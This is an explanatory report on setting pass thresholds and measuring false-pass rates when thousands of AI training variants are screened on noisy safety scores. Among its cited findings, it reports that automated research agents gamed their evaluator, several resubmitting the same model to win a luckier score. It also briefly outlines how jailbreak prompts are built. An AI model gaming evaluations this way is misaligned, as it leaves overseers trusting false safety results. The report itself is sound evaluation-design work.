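# Pass thresholds and false-pass rates when thousands of training variants are screened on noisy safety metrics

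## What a pass or fail decision on a noisy safety score involves

A training variant is an altered version of an AI model, or the altered training recipe behind it. Someone changes the training data, the objective or a setting and trains again, producing a model that behaves a little differently. Before the variant replaces the model already in use (the incumbent), its developer wants to know whether the change made it less safe. The developer usually tests the variant on a set of prompts, counts the unsafe answers, and accepts the variant if the count is low enough. The rule for deciding whether the variant passes is the gate, and the highest count that passes is the pass threshold.

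The count is noisy. A language model picks its words partly at random, so testing the same variant twice will usually give two different counts, and the grading and the training run add more noise. A variant that has become less safe can therefore pass by luck. Any test on a sample carries this risk, including drug trials and factory inspections, but the small risks add up when thousands of variants are tested.

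### Where the variants come from

Until recently people devised the variants, which was slow. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 did this work instead. Their task was to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and its peers' results, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour on one GPU, sent the result to a separate evaluator, and repeated the process. Across all runs the agents wrote up 1,601 methods. Many were similar. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained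 the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

A search like this costs little. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers for ideas, and 1,601 half-hour training runs take about 800 GPU-hours. A company or a funded laboratory could easily afford a search three times that size on small models. Searches that large are harder to run on large models for now. When Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to repair an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, it tested a little over 50 solutions in about 60 hours.

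It is harder to establish how many variants the AI companies themselves produce. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story from September 2026, gives Anthropic's own figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Neither figure is a count of model variants. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that an outside review by the evaluation organisation METR found AI serving largely as a research assistant, which suggests heavy use of AI with people still in charge. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration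 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative. The best public evidence for searches in the thousands remains the 1,601 methods, on small models with short training runs.

Such a search can produce less safe models even if nobody intends harm. Chen and colleagues note that repairing one failure can worsen another, so in the Opus 4.8 experiment they used a safety gate that rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten failures. Their main experiments also had a pass/fail check, but it covered general capability (mathematics, college-level knowledge, following instructions), while the safety scores were what the agents tried to raise. Much of the recent experimental work on gates also concerns task performance, and its lessons apply to safety by analogy.

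### How a safety score comes about

Testers first collect prompts that might draw out the behaviour in question. The jailbreak tests of Chen and colleagues, for instance, disguise harmful requests with an adversarial suffix (text added to defeat the refusal), a roleplay persona or a rewording. The model under test answers the prompts, and a scorer marks each answer as safe or unsafe. The scorer may be a fixed rule, such as a text match, or a second language model, called a judge. For longer tasks, the scorer grades the transcript of the whole multi-turn exchange. The measured rate is the number of unsafe answers divided by the total number of answers.

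The measured rate is an estimate of the true failure rate *p*, the probability that a sampled response to a prompt drawn from the test distribution is unsafe. Nobody observes *p* directly. If a variant gives 12 unsafe answers in 1,000, its measured rate is 1.2%, but its true rate could easily be 1% or 1.5%. A true rate of 2% is less plausible but possible.

Some agents in the experiment realized they could exploit noise in the scores. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent described the scoring as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A lucky rerun of an already effective method reached the top three on its leaderboard.

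Published scores are often more complex than a simple rate. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score training closed. They then take the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so the whole score is zero if any one benchmark shows no improvement. Noise in each benchmark adds noise to the composite score. The two errors below are easier to see with a simple count of failures.

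### Two errors and one curve

A gate requires the developer to choose, before looking at any results, the failure rate that counts as too unsafe. A variant is degraded if its true failure rate is at or above that level. A false pass occurs when a degraded variant passes, and the false-pass rate, α, is the probability that any one degraded variant passes. A false fail occurs when an acceptable variant fails, and the false-fail rate, β, is the probability that any one acceptable variant fails.

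A false pass can replace the incumbent with a less safe model, which then becomes the starting point for later variants, while a false fail discards a usable change and wastes the computation used on it. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) calls α the "false acceptance rate" and 1 − β, the share of safe changes that pass, the "true positive rate".

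In this example, a search yields 5,000 variants, of which 250 (5%) are degraded. The incumbent and the 4,750 acceptable variants fail on 1% of responses, and the degraded variants fail on 2%. The developer tests each variant on 1,000 independent responses and passes it if it has at most 15 failures, a measured rate of 1.5%. All of these numbers are assumed, and the 5% in particular is not based on any measurement. Real variants would have a range of failure rates instead of only two. The example also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes.

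An acceptable variant produces 10 failures on average, and about 95% of acceptable variants produce 15 or fewer and pass. A degraded variant produces 20 on average, but the count typically varies by four or five in either direction, and in about 15% of tests it is 15 or lower. The false-pass rate is therefore about 15% and the false-fail rate about 5%. At that false-pass rate, about 38 of the 250 degraded variants pass.

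The same calculation works for any true failure rate. With *n* responses and a pass threshold of *c* failures, the probability of passing is the binomial sum

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from 0 to c,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* responses fail. Plotted against *p*, this gives the operating characteristic curve of the gate, a term from industrial quality control, where inspectors accept or reject a whole batch of goods on a sample. For 1,000 responses and a threshold of 15, some points on the curve are:

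| True failure rate | Probability of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 1.25% | 81% |
| 1.5% | 57% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 2.5% | 2% |
| 3% | 0.2% |

A perfect gate's curve would drop straight down at the unacceptable level, with every variant below that level passing and every other variant failing. The real curve falls gradually. A variant with a true rate of 1.5% has roughly a 50% chance of passing, and neither outcome is clearly an error, because the variant is worse than the incumbent but not bad enough to count as degraded. A variant exactly at the 2% line has a 15% chance of passing, and worse variants pass less often, so 15% is the highest false-pass rate for any degraded variant under this gate.

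A developer can move the threshold, which shifts the slope sideways and lowers one error while raising the other, or collect more responses, which makes the slope steeper. No threshold removes false passes entirely. A model that fails 2% of the time still has about a 1.7 in a billion chance of giving 1,000 safe responses in a row. That chance is negligible in practice, but Scrivens proves that where the measurements of safe and unsafe changes overlap, a gate that classifies on those measurements can have a false-pass rate of exactly zero only if it also rejects every safe change. He avoids this limit with a gate that accepts a change only if there is a mathematical proof that it is safe. When he demonstrated such a gate on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it passed about 35% of safe changes, on the condition that some estimated constants in the proof were right.

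The farther apart the scores of safe and unsafe changes are, the less severe the trade-off. For measurements that follow a bell curve, Scrivens gives the highest achievable pass rate for safe changes as Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + Δ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, α is the false-pass rate and Δ is the distance between the two group averages in standard deviations. A pass rate of 95% at a false-pass rate of 15% corresponds to a Δ of about 2.7. For gates based on features of a model's parameters, Scrivens cites separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 in three systems. At a separation of 0.09, a gate with a false-pass rate of 15% would pass only about 17% of safe changes, compared with 15% if it passed changes at random. Sampling a model's behavior is resource-intensive, but in the example it gives much greater separation.

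### Which hypothesis the test has to disprove

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis and rejects it only if the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Rejecting a true null is a type I error, and keeping a false one is a type II error. Whether wrongly passing a variant is a type I or type II error depends on the choice of null, which differs across work on gates.

Throughout this report, the null hypothesis is that the variant is degraded, and the variant passes only if the evidence is strong enough to reject that hypothesis. A false pass is therefore a type I error, and a false fail is a type II error.

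The capability check that Chen and colleagues used reverses the burden of proof. It disqualifies a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval (the range of true scores that fits the data) lies entirely below the base model's on at least one benchmark. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own prompts and keep the rewrites that seem to help on school mathematics and science questions. It uses a third null hypothesis, "the candidate is not better", so adopting a change that makes no difference counts as an error. This would often be too strict for a safety gate, because a developer may want a variant for its speed or capability and ask only that it be no less safe.

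The choice of null hypothesis matters most when the test is small. Suppose the developer in the example collected 100 responses per variant instead of 1,000 and allowed the customary 5% chance of a type I error. If the null is "this variant is acceptable", the developer may reject only variants with more than three failures, and about 86% of the degraded variants pass. If the null is "this variant is degraded", no variant can pass, because even one with a 2% failure rate has zero failures in 13% of tests. A developer who tests less therefore approves more variants under the first null but loses good variants under the second. The second gives developers a better incentive for a safety gate, which is the main argument for adopting it.

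With 1,000 responses, the lenient convention would set the threshold at 15, because acceptable variants exceed 15 in 4.8% of tests, just under the customary 5% limit. Under the stricter convention, the same threshold has a type I error rate of 15%, three times what most fields would tolerate in a single test.

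## Measuring how noisy the safety score is

The 15% false-pass rate in the example assumes that the 1,000 responses are independent and that the judge makes no mistakes. Real tests rarely meet either condition, and a developer who relies on them will usually pass more degraded variants, or fail more good ones, than the calculation predicts. The developer should therefore measure the noise before setting a threshold. Collecting more responses reduces some of it and leaves the rest untouched:

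| Source of variation | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Decoding (random word choice) | More responses, to the same prompts or to new ones |
| Choice of prompts | More prompts |
| Judge's mistakes | A better judge, or a correction based on human labels |
| Evaluation configuration | Fixing it in advance, or averaging over several |
| Training seed | More training runs |

### Decoding

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment and then picks one. The temperature controls how often it picks a fragment other than the most likely one, and the seed is the number that starts the random number generator. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely fragment, so in theory the same prompt always gets the same response.

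Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled the 70,080 responses as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received different labels in different runs. Labels changed for 9.5% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.6% at temperature 1. Larsen suggests that rounding differences in GPU arithmetic cause the variation at temperature 0.

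Testing at temperature 0 therefore doesn't remove all the noise, and it may misstate the failure rate in deployment. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model that looks safe at temperature 0 may produce harmful answers fairly often at the settings people use. Temperature can change the true failure rate as well as the noise around it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned Llama models complied with more harmful requests on average when the temperature was raised from 0 to 0.7, while fine-tuned Mistral models showed no clear difference. A developer should fix the temperature at its deployment value and treat only the variation between seeds as noise.

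Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt. A single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses for 92.4% of prompts, three matched it for 95.0%, and ten for 97.8%. But a majority label can hide failures that matter for a safety gate. A prompt with 18 refusals and two harmful answers counts as a refusal, although the model fails on it 10% of the time. Adding new prompts usually improves the estimate of the overall failure rate more than collecting extra responses to the same prompts.

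### Prompts and the effective sample size

Some prompts almost never produce an unsafe answer and others often do. Suppose a test uses *n* prompts with *k* responses each, and prompt *i* has its own failure probability pᵢ, with an average of *p* over the test distribution. The variance of the measured rate then has two parts:

Var = σ_B²/n + σ_W²/(nk)

Here σ_B² is the variance of pᵢ between prompts, and σ_W² is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance within a prompt. They add up to p(1 − p), the variance of a single response to a random prompt. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the contribution of σ_W² to the score's variance.

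The between-prompt share of the total, ρ = σ_B²/(p(1 − p)), is also the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. Substituting it gives

Var = p(1 − p)/(nk) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a term from survey research, where ten interviews in one household give less information than one interview in each of ten households. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size. This equals the number of responses when ρ is 0 and falls to the number of prompts when ρ is 1, because all responses to a prompt then agree.

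Suppose the developer in the example collected the 1,000 responses from 100 prompts, with ten responses each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the effective sample size is about 182. Other ways of dividing up the 1,000 responses give:

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.5 | 667 |
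| 200 | 5 | 3 | 333 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 | 182 |
| 50 | 20 | 10.5 | 95 |

With 100 prompts, the effective sample size can never exceed n/ρ = 200, even with a million responses to each.

With 1,000 independent responses, the number of failures for a degraded variant has a standard deviation of about 4.4. With 100 prompts and ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 10.4, while the average gap between degraded and acceptable variants is still ten failures. The share of degraded variants that pass, with 15 failures or fewer, would rise from 15% to roughly a third, and the share of acceptable variants that fail would rise from 5% to over a fifth. The exact figures depend on how the failures are spread over the prompts.

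Setting ρ to 0.5 is an assumption, but it doesn't look extreme. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that 68% of prompts received the same label in all 20 runs, so much of the variation must lie between prompts. A different prompt set could give a quite different ρ.

Safety tests often have too few prompts to measure a failure rate precisely. According to Beyer and colleagues, the common jailbreak datasets contain between 100 and 500 prompts. They calculate that if a model fails on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, describes a false alarm caused by too few prompts. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to a model's inputs seemed to shift a statistic about its most toxic responses by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the shift was 0.009. The statistic used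 only the most toxic 5% of responses, so in the pilot it was based on just 100 responses. A gate for rare failures has even less data, since 1,000 responses from the incumbent contain about ten failures.

Adding prompts doesn't fix a test distribution that is wrong. Beyer and colleagues criticize the usual datasets for being repetitive, in English and limited to a single exchange. A thousand more prompts of the same type would only give a more precise estimate of how the model handles that type.

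Testing the incumbent and the variant on the same prompts removes some of the between-prompt noise from the difference between them, because a hard prompt tends to raise both counts. It also correlates the errors of different variants, which matters when thousands of them are screened against the same threshold.

### The judge

A judge can miss an unsafe response or flag a safe one. Let *t* be its true-positive rate, the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of safe responses that it flags. The rate the developer observes is, on average,

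observed rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f.

When failures are rare, nearly all responses are safe, so even a small *f* raises the observed failure rate substantially. If the incumbent's true rate is 1%, a judge with *t* = 90% and *f* = 1% would flag 1.89% of its responses. With a threshold of 15 in 1,000, only about 22% of acceptable variants would pass. Missed failures lower the observed rate. If the judge never flags a safe response but catches only 60% of unsafe ones, a degraded variant's observed rate falls from 2% to 1.2%, and its chance of passing rises from 15% to about 85%.

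Collecting more responses makes the estimate of the observed failure rate more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias caused by the judge's mistakes, even if those mistakes are completely random. If the judge mislabels a random 1% of all responses, the incumbent's observed failure rate would be 1.98%, nearly twice its true rate of 1%.

If *t* and *f* are the same for every variant, the judge's errors change all scores by the same formula. The variants keep their order on average, and the gap between two of them shrinks by the factor *t* − *f*. A comparison with the incumbent can therefore still show which is safer, though it needs more responses. Independent noise affects each variant separately, so a retest will catch many of the degraded variants that scored well by chance. A retest won't help if the judge doesn't recognize a certain kind of unsafe answer, because every variant that gives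 such answers will score too well every time.

Variants don't always share the judge's error. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on about 5.3 million responses and found that their measured attack success rates differed by up to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. The gap varied even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B base, and variants in a training search also share a base. An error specific to one variant doesn't cancel when variants are compared, and it doesn't average out.

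Larsen also ran two judges on the same 35,040 responses. His abstract reports 91.7% agreement, but the counts in the body work out to 89.0%. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 5.6% of the responses as full compliance, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 8.3%. If a fixed limit fell between those two figures, the same set of responses would pass with Llama as the judge and fail with Haiku.

### Correcting the test with human labels

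Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for the judge with a small set of responses that people have labelled. Their null hypothesis is also that the model is degraded. Let p₀ be the unacceptable failure rate. The judge labels the human-labelled set too, which gives estimates of *t* and *f*, and then labels a much larger set on its own. The unacceptable level translates into an observed rate of q₀ = f + (t − f)p₀, and the model passes if the judge's rate is below

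c = q₀ − 1.645 × √[ q₀(1 − q₀)/N + p₀²t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − p₀)²f(1 − f)/m₀ ].

*N* is the number of responses that only the judge has labelled, m₁ is the number that people labelled unsafe, and m₀ is the number they labelled safe. The factor 1.645 corresponds to a false-pass rate of 5%. The first term under the root is ordinary sampling noise, which falls as the judge labels more responses. The other two terms come from uncertainty about the judge, and only more human labels reduce them.

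With p₀ = 2% and the judge with *t* = 90% and *f* = 1%, q₀ is 2.78%. If the judge labels 10,000 responses and people label 1,000, of which 20 are unsafe, the threshold is about 2.16%. An acceptable variant with a true rate of 1% has an expected observed rate of 1.89% and passes about 77% of the time. If the developer used only the 1,000 human labels, with a threshold of 12 failures, the variant would pass about 79% of the time, so adding the judge's 10,000 labels doesn't help.

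Feng and colleagues derive the condition for their test to beat human labels alone. For large samples, the judge must satisfy

(t − f)² > [ p₀²t(1 − t)/p + (1 − p₀)²f(1 − f)/(1 − p) ] / [ p(1 − p) ].

In this example the left side is 0.79 and the right side is 1.33, so the judge isn't accurate enough. With *t* still at 90%, it would need a false-positive rate below about 0.45%. The rarer the failures a gate screens for, the more accurate its judge must be.

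Their experiments mostly concern far higher failure rates. The simulations set the unacceptable failure rate at 25% and used 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. They also tested toxicity classifiers on two datasets of online comments, and the safety of answers from the language model Alpaca-7B on a third dataset, with 1,000 repeated trials per setting. They report that false passes stayed within the intended 5%, and that with a reliable judge the test wrongly failed fewer acceptable models than a test using human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference, a competing method that adjusts the failure rate in the human-labelled set by the difference between the judge's rates on the large set and the human-labelled set, usually did better still.

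Small human-labelled sets can mislead badly. In one example, a hate-speech classifier should have failed because its true error rate was 41%, above the 30% limit. With one sample of 25 labelled comments, the judge's estimated *f* was 53% and the classifier passed. With another sample of 25, the estimate was 0% and the classifier failed. Feng and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often this happens. They claim a finite-sample guarantee in their abstract, but their theorem bounds the false-pass rate by the chosen level plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. They acknowledge that their approximations may be poor for rare failures. At a failure rate of 1%, 100 human labels would contain about one unsafe response, far too few to estimate *t*.

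The method also requires that the human labels are correct, that *t* and *f* apply to the model under test, and that nobody has chosen the judge using the same labelled set. The second requirement is the hardest to check when there are thousands of variants. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 outputs by hand for each new attack or defence, which would mean 500,000 labels for 5,000 variants. A more realistic plan is to calibrate the judge on the incumbent and hand-check the few variants that the developer might adopt.

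### The evaluation configuration

Running a safety benchmark requires choosing how to word the instructions around each prompt, how many worked examples to include, which decoding settings to use, and how to score the output. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested how much these choices matter for three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen, Mistral and Yi). It combined four prompt templates, three decoding settings, three example counts and two scoring methods, which gave 612 combinations of model, benchmark and configuration.

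For each pair of models, they calculated the percentage of configurations that ranked the pair in the opposite order from the majority, so 50% would mean an even split. The table gives the least stable pair on each benchmark and how many of the six possible rankings of the three models occurred under at least one configuration.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Configurations against the majority | Rankings that occurred |
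|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | Refusal of harmless requests | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 25.0% | 3 |

On XSTest, a tester could produce any ranking of the three models by choosing a suitable configuration. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because they count every reversal, however small the difference in scores, and some reversals come from switching between two scoring methods that measure different things. When Li and colleagues kept only the configurations closest to common practice, the reversals on CrowS-Pairs disappeared, but up to 40.7% of configurations on TruthfulQA still went against the majority.

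Beyer and colleagues found similar sensitivity in jailbreak tests, which the study above didn't cover. The success rate of one attack on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 71% to 85% under reasonable choices of chat template, token filter and numerical precision. It was 47% without a system message.

A developer can avoid much of this by fixing the configuration before the search and using it for the incumbent and every variant. The choice of configuration still matters, because interactions, such as a template that helps one model and hurts another, accounted for 41% to 54% of the variance in the analysis by Li and colleagues. A variant may therefore look as safe as the incumbent under one template and worse under another. Testing the finalists under several plausible configurations would catch some of these cases.

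Compressing a model can change its safety score. Li and colleagues ran their main tests on models compressed to 4 bits per parameter. In a smaller comparison with 16-bit versions, the score typically differed by 1.7 percentage points, but in one case it differed by 20.7. A developer who screens compressed variants to save memory should retest the full-precision version before deploying it.

### The training seed: certifying a checkpoint or a recipe

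Training is also random. The seed determines, among other things, the order of the training examples, so the same recipe produces a different model with each seed. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general-purpose instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, from which safety-related questions had been removed. They trained for five passes through the data, saved a model after each pass, and repeated every run with five seeds. Including a follow-up experiment in which Llama trained on its own answers, this produced 150 models. They measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled.

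The most extreme case was Llama after four passes through Dolly, which fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Part of that gap is decoding noise, since the responses were sampled at temperature 0.7. For a single model at these rates, sampling noise has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so five scores would typically span a little under five points. The observed gap is about twice as wide, although choosing the most extreme of many cases exaggerates it. The noise did not change the main conclusion that fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca made the models substantially more harmful in every setting.

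How a developer should treat variation between training seeds depends on whether they are using the gate to certify a checkpoint (one particular set of trained weights) or a recipe (the procedure that produced those weights). If the developer will deploy exactly the weights that were tested, the seed is not a source of error, because its effect is already part of that model's true failure rate. To certify a recipe, the developer has to know what it produces across many seeds, and a single checkpoint provides only one sample.

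With *m* training runs, the variance of the average score is (σ_T² + σ_M²)/m, where σ_T² is the variance of the true failure rate between runs and σ_M² is the measurement variance of one score. This assumes that measurement errors are independent between runs, so each run would need its own prompts. More responses reduce σ_M² but not σ_T². Suppose a recipe produces checkpoints whose failure rates are normally distributed, with a mean of 1.5% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. About one checkpoint in six is then degraded. The developer might correctly pass an acceptable checkpoint after thorough testing, then retrain with the same recipe and deploy a degraded one.

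An automated search can easily blur the distinction between a training method and a model trained with it. Chen and colleagues' agents were looking for training methods, but they submitted trained models to the evaluator. A developer who wants to reuse a winning method on another model, or with fresh data, needs to run the training with several seeds and test the resulting models again.

### Scoring the incumbent against itself

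Before judging any variant, the developer should test the incumbent repeatedly as though it were a series of new variants. Any difference between the scores must then be noise. The procedure is:

1. Fix the configuration, including the judge and its instructions, at the settings that the variants will face.
2. Run the incumbent through the whole test about 20 times on the same prompts, with new decoding seeds. Five runs would give the standard deviation to within about 35%, and 20 runs to within about 16%.
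3. Use the repeated responses to estimate ρ, and repeat the test on fresh prompts.
4. Have people label a sample of the responses, and estimate *t* and *f*.
5. Retrain the incumbent with at least five new seeds and score each result several times. Subtract the measurement variance from the variance between the retrained models to estimate σ_T².

The third step is easy to skip, but skipping it can make the score look much more precise than it is. Suppose the incumbent's true failure rate is 1%, the test has 100 prompts with ten responses each, and ρ is 0.5. The standard deviation of the failure count is 2.2 when the test is repeated on the same prompts and 7.4 when it is repeated on fresh ones. A developer who repeated the test only on the same prompts would conclude that the score was more than three times as precise as it is. Estimating ρ also takes a large set of prompts when failures are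 rare, because only a few of 100 prompts may ever produce one.

If the spread on the same prompts is much larger than the binomial formula predicts (about 3.1 failures for the incumbent), something else is adding noise. The judge may be grading the same response differently each time, or the testing software may have changed between runs. The spread also shows how much an unchanged model's score can vary by chance when it is resubmitted, which some of Chen and colleagues' agents exploited.

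At the scale of that study, five half-hour retraining runs take only 2.5 GPU-hours, compared with 2,500 for 5,000 variants. For a large model, five extra training runs may take more compute than the developer can spare. The developer can then certify checkpoints but should make no claim about recipes.

The incumbent's noise may not match the variants'. Fraser and colleagues tested each model five times, and the scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for base models. A developer should therefore repeat the measurement on a few variants from different parts of the search, and use the largest noise estimate if the estimates differ.

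## Setting the threshold and tolerance band for one variant

To set a pass threshold, the developer needs to know how noisy the score is. They also have to decide which failure rate is unacceptable, whether to compare the variant with a fixed limit or with the incumbent, and how often the test may pass an unacceptable variant or fail an acceptable one. Those decisions determine how many responses the test needs. The figures below are for a single variant. A search through thousands uses the same calculation but needs a stricter false-pass rate.

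### The unacceptable failure rate

In the running example, a variant is degraded if it fails on 2% of responses or more, twice the incumbent's rate. That limit can't be derived from statistics. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide to pass/fail decisions on measured quantities, treats the choice of limit as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of exceeding it. A developer can estimate those consequences by converting the failure rate into a number of unsafe answers. If users sent 100,000 prompts a day like those in the test, a rise from 1% to 2% would mean 1,000 more unsafe answers every day. Different kinds of failure may need different limits, since that increase might be tolerable for rude replies but not for instructions on making a weapon.

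Drug regulators face a similar question when a new drug might have more side effects than an existing one. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) covers trials of "non-inferior safety", which aim to show that a treatment doesn't increase a risk by an unacceptable amount. Before the trial, the company running it must fix a margin, the largest acceptable increase in risk, and justify it on clinical grounds. The agency strongly discourages later changes because the company would struggle to prove that the results hadn't influenced them.

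The agency gives two more rules for trials of a drug's effectiveness, and both make sense for a safety gate. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out a difference that matters, the company should admit this rather than choose a wider margin that the trial can meet. A developer who can collect only 200 responses per variant could raise the unacceptable rate from 2% to 5%, and about 95% of acceptable variants would then pass. But the gate would no longer screen for the increase the developer was worried about.

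The other rule bars a company from planning a wider margin because it expects the drug to have another advantage, such as being easier to take. Likewise, a developer shouldn't loosen the safety margin in advance because it expects a variant to be faster or more capable. The developer can weigh those benefits once the test has shown how safe the variant is.

### A fixed limit or a comparison with the incumbent

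A fixed limit stays the same when the incumbent changes, but it can allow a large deterioration. If the incumbent fails on 0.2% of responses, a variant that fails on 1.9% is within a 2% limit even though it fails nearly ten times as often. A fixed limit also depends on the judge's absolute accuracy, and Larsen's two judges differed enough that the same responses could pass with one and fail with the other.

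Comparing the variant with the incumbent removes some of the measurement errors that affect both models, but it ignores the incumbent's faults. If the incumbent fails on 5% of responses, a one-point margin allows a variant that fails on 5.9%. Small permitted increases can also add up when each accepted variant becomes the next incumbent. A developer can require a variant to stay both under a fixed limit and within a margin of the incumbent, which avoids the worst weaknesses of each approach.

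If the incumbent's failure rate is known to be 1%, as in the example, a limit of 2% and a margin of one percentage point are the same requirement. In practice the developer has to estimate that rate. An estimate from 1,000 responses has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, and the same error enters every comparison between a variant and the incumbent. With 50,000 responses, the standard error falls to about 0.04 points. Testing 50 variants takes the same number of responses, so the larger incumbent test adds only 1% to the total needed to screen 5,000 variants.

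### "Not significantly worse" and "shown to be no worse"

A developer can pass a variant unless it is significantly worse than the incumbent, or pass it only if the test shows that any degradation is smaller than the margin. The null hypothesis under the first rule is that the variant is acceptable. The second rule, which clinical researchers call a non-inferiority test, starts from the null hypothesis that the variant is degraded by at least the margin.

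The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) uses the second rule. Its null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse than the existing one by the margin *M* or more. The drug passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is below *M*. The guidance doesn't cover tests of a drug's safety, but the statistical method is the same.

For a count of failures, the developer can calculate the non-inferiority threshold with the exact binomial test. Let p₁ be the unacceptable failure rate and *x* the number of failures in *n* independent responses. The p-value is the probability that a variant with a failure rate of exactly p₁ would produce *x* or fewer failures, which is the binomial sum behind the operating characteristic curve with p = p₁ and c = x. The variant passes if the p-value is at most α, and the threshold is the largest *x* for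 which this holds. With 1,000 responses and an unacceptable rate of 2%, 12 failures give a p-value of 3.8% and 13 give 6.4%, so the threshold at a 5% level is 12. The true false-pass rate is 3.8% rather than 5% because the count can only be a whole number. Equivalently, the developer can calculate a one-sided 95% upper limit for the variant's failure rate and check that it is below 2%. The upper limit is about 1.9% for 12 failures and 2.1% for 13.

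The table applies both rules at a 5% level to the running example.

| Responses | Threshold if the variant passes unless significantly worse | Degraded variants that pass | Threshold under non-inferiority | Degraded variants that pass | Acceptable variants that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 86% | none | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 5 | 79% | 0 | 2% | 13% |
| 500 | 9 | 46% | 4 | 3% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 15% | 12 | 4% | 79% |
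| 2,000 | 28 | 3% | 29 | 4% | 98% |

The first rule passes at least 95% of acceptable variants whatever the size of the test, so developers have an incentive to run small tests. A developer who cuts the test from 1,000 responses to 200 saves 80% of the cost and rejects no more acceptable variants, but the share of degraded variants that pass rises from 15% to 79%. Under the non-inferiority rule, the same cut keeps the share of degraded variants that pass below 5% but lowers the share of acceptable variants that pass from 79% to 13%.

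At 2,000 responses the two thresholds are nearly equal, and in larger tests the first rule becomes the stricter one. With 10,000 responses it fails any variant with a measured rate above about 1.17%, while the non-inferiority threshold is about 1.76%. A variant with a true rate of 1.25% would fail the first rule about three-quarters of the time and nearly always pass the non-inferiority rule. If the developer considers an increase of 0.25 percentage points acceptable, the first rule rejects good variants.

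FDA describes the same two situations in drug trials. In the first, the two drugs perform equally well, but the confidence interval is too wide to establish non-inferiority. A variant with two failures in 200 responses is in this position, because its measured rate of 1% matches the incumbent's but its upper confidence limit is about 3.1%. In the second, the interval lies entirely between zero and the margin, so the new drug is significantly worse but still non-inferior. A developer should decide beforehand whether to accept variants in the second situation.

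The first rule is appropriate when a wrongful penalty is the main concern. OIML gives the example of a speed limit of 100 km/h, enforced with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2% of the measured speed. To be at least 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more. This protects drivers but lets some who were speeding go free. A safety gate has to protect the model's users, and wrongly rejecting a variant does the variant no harm.

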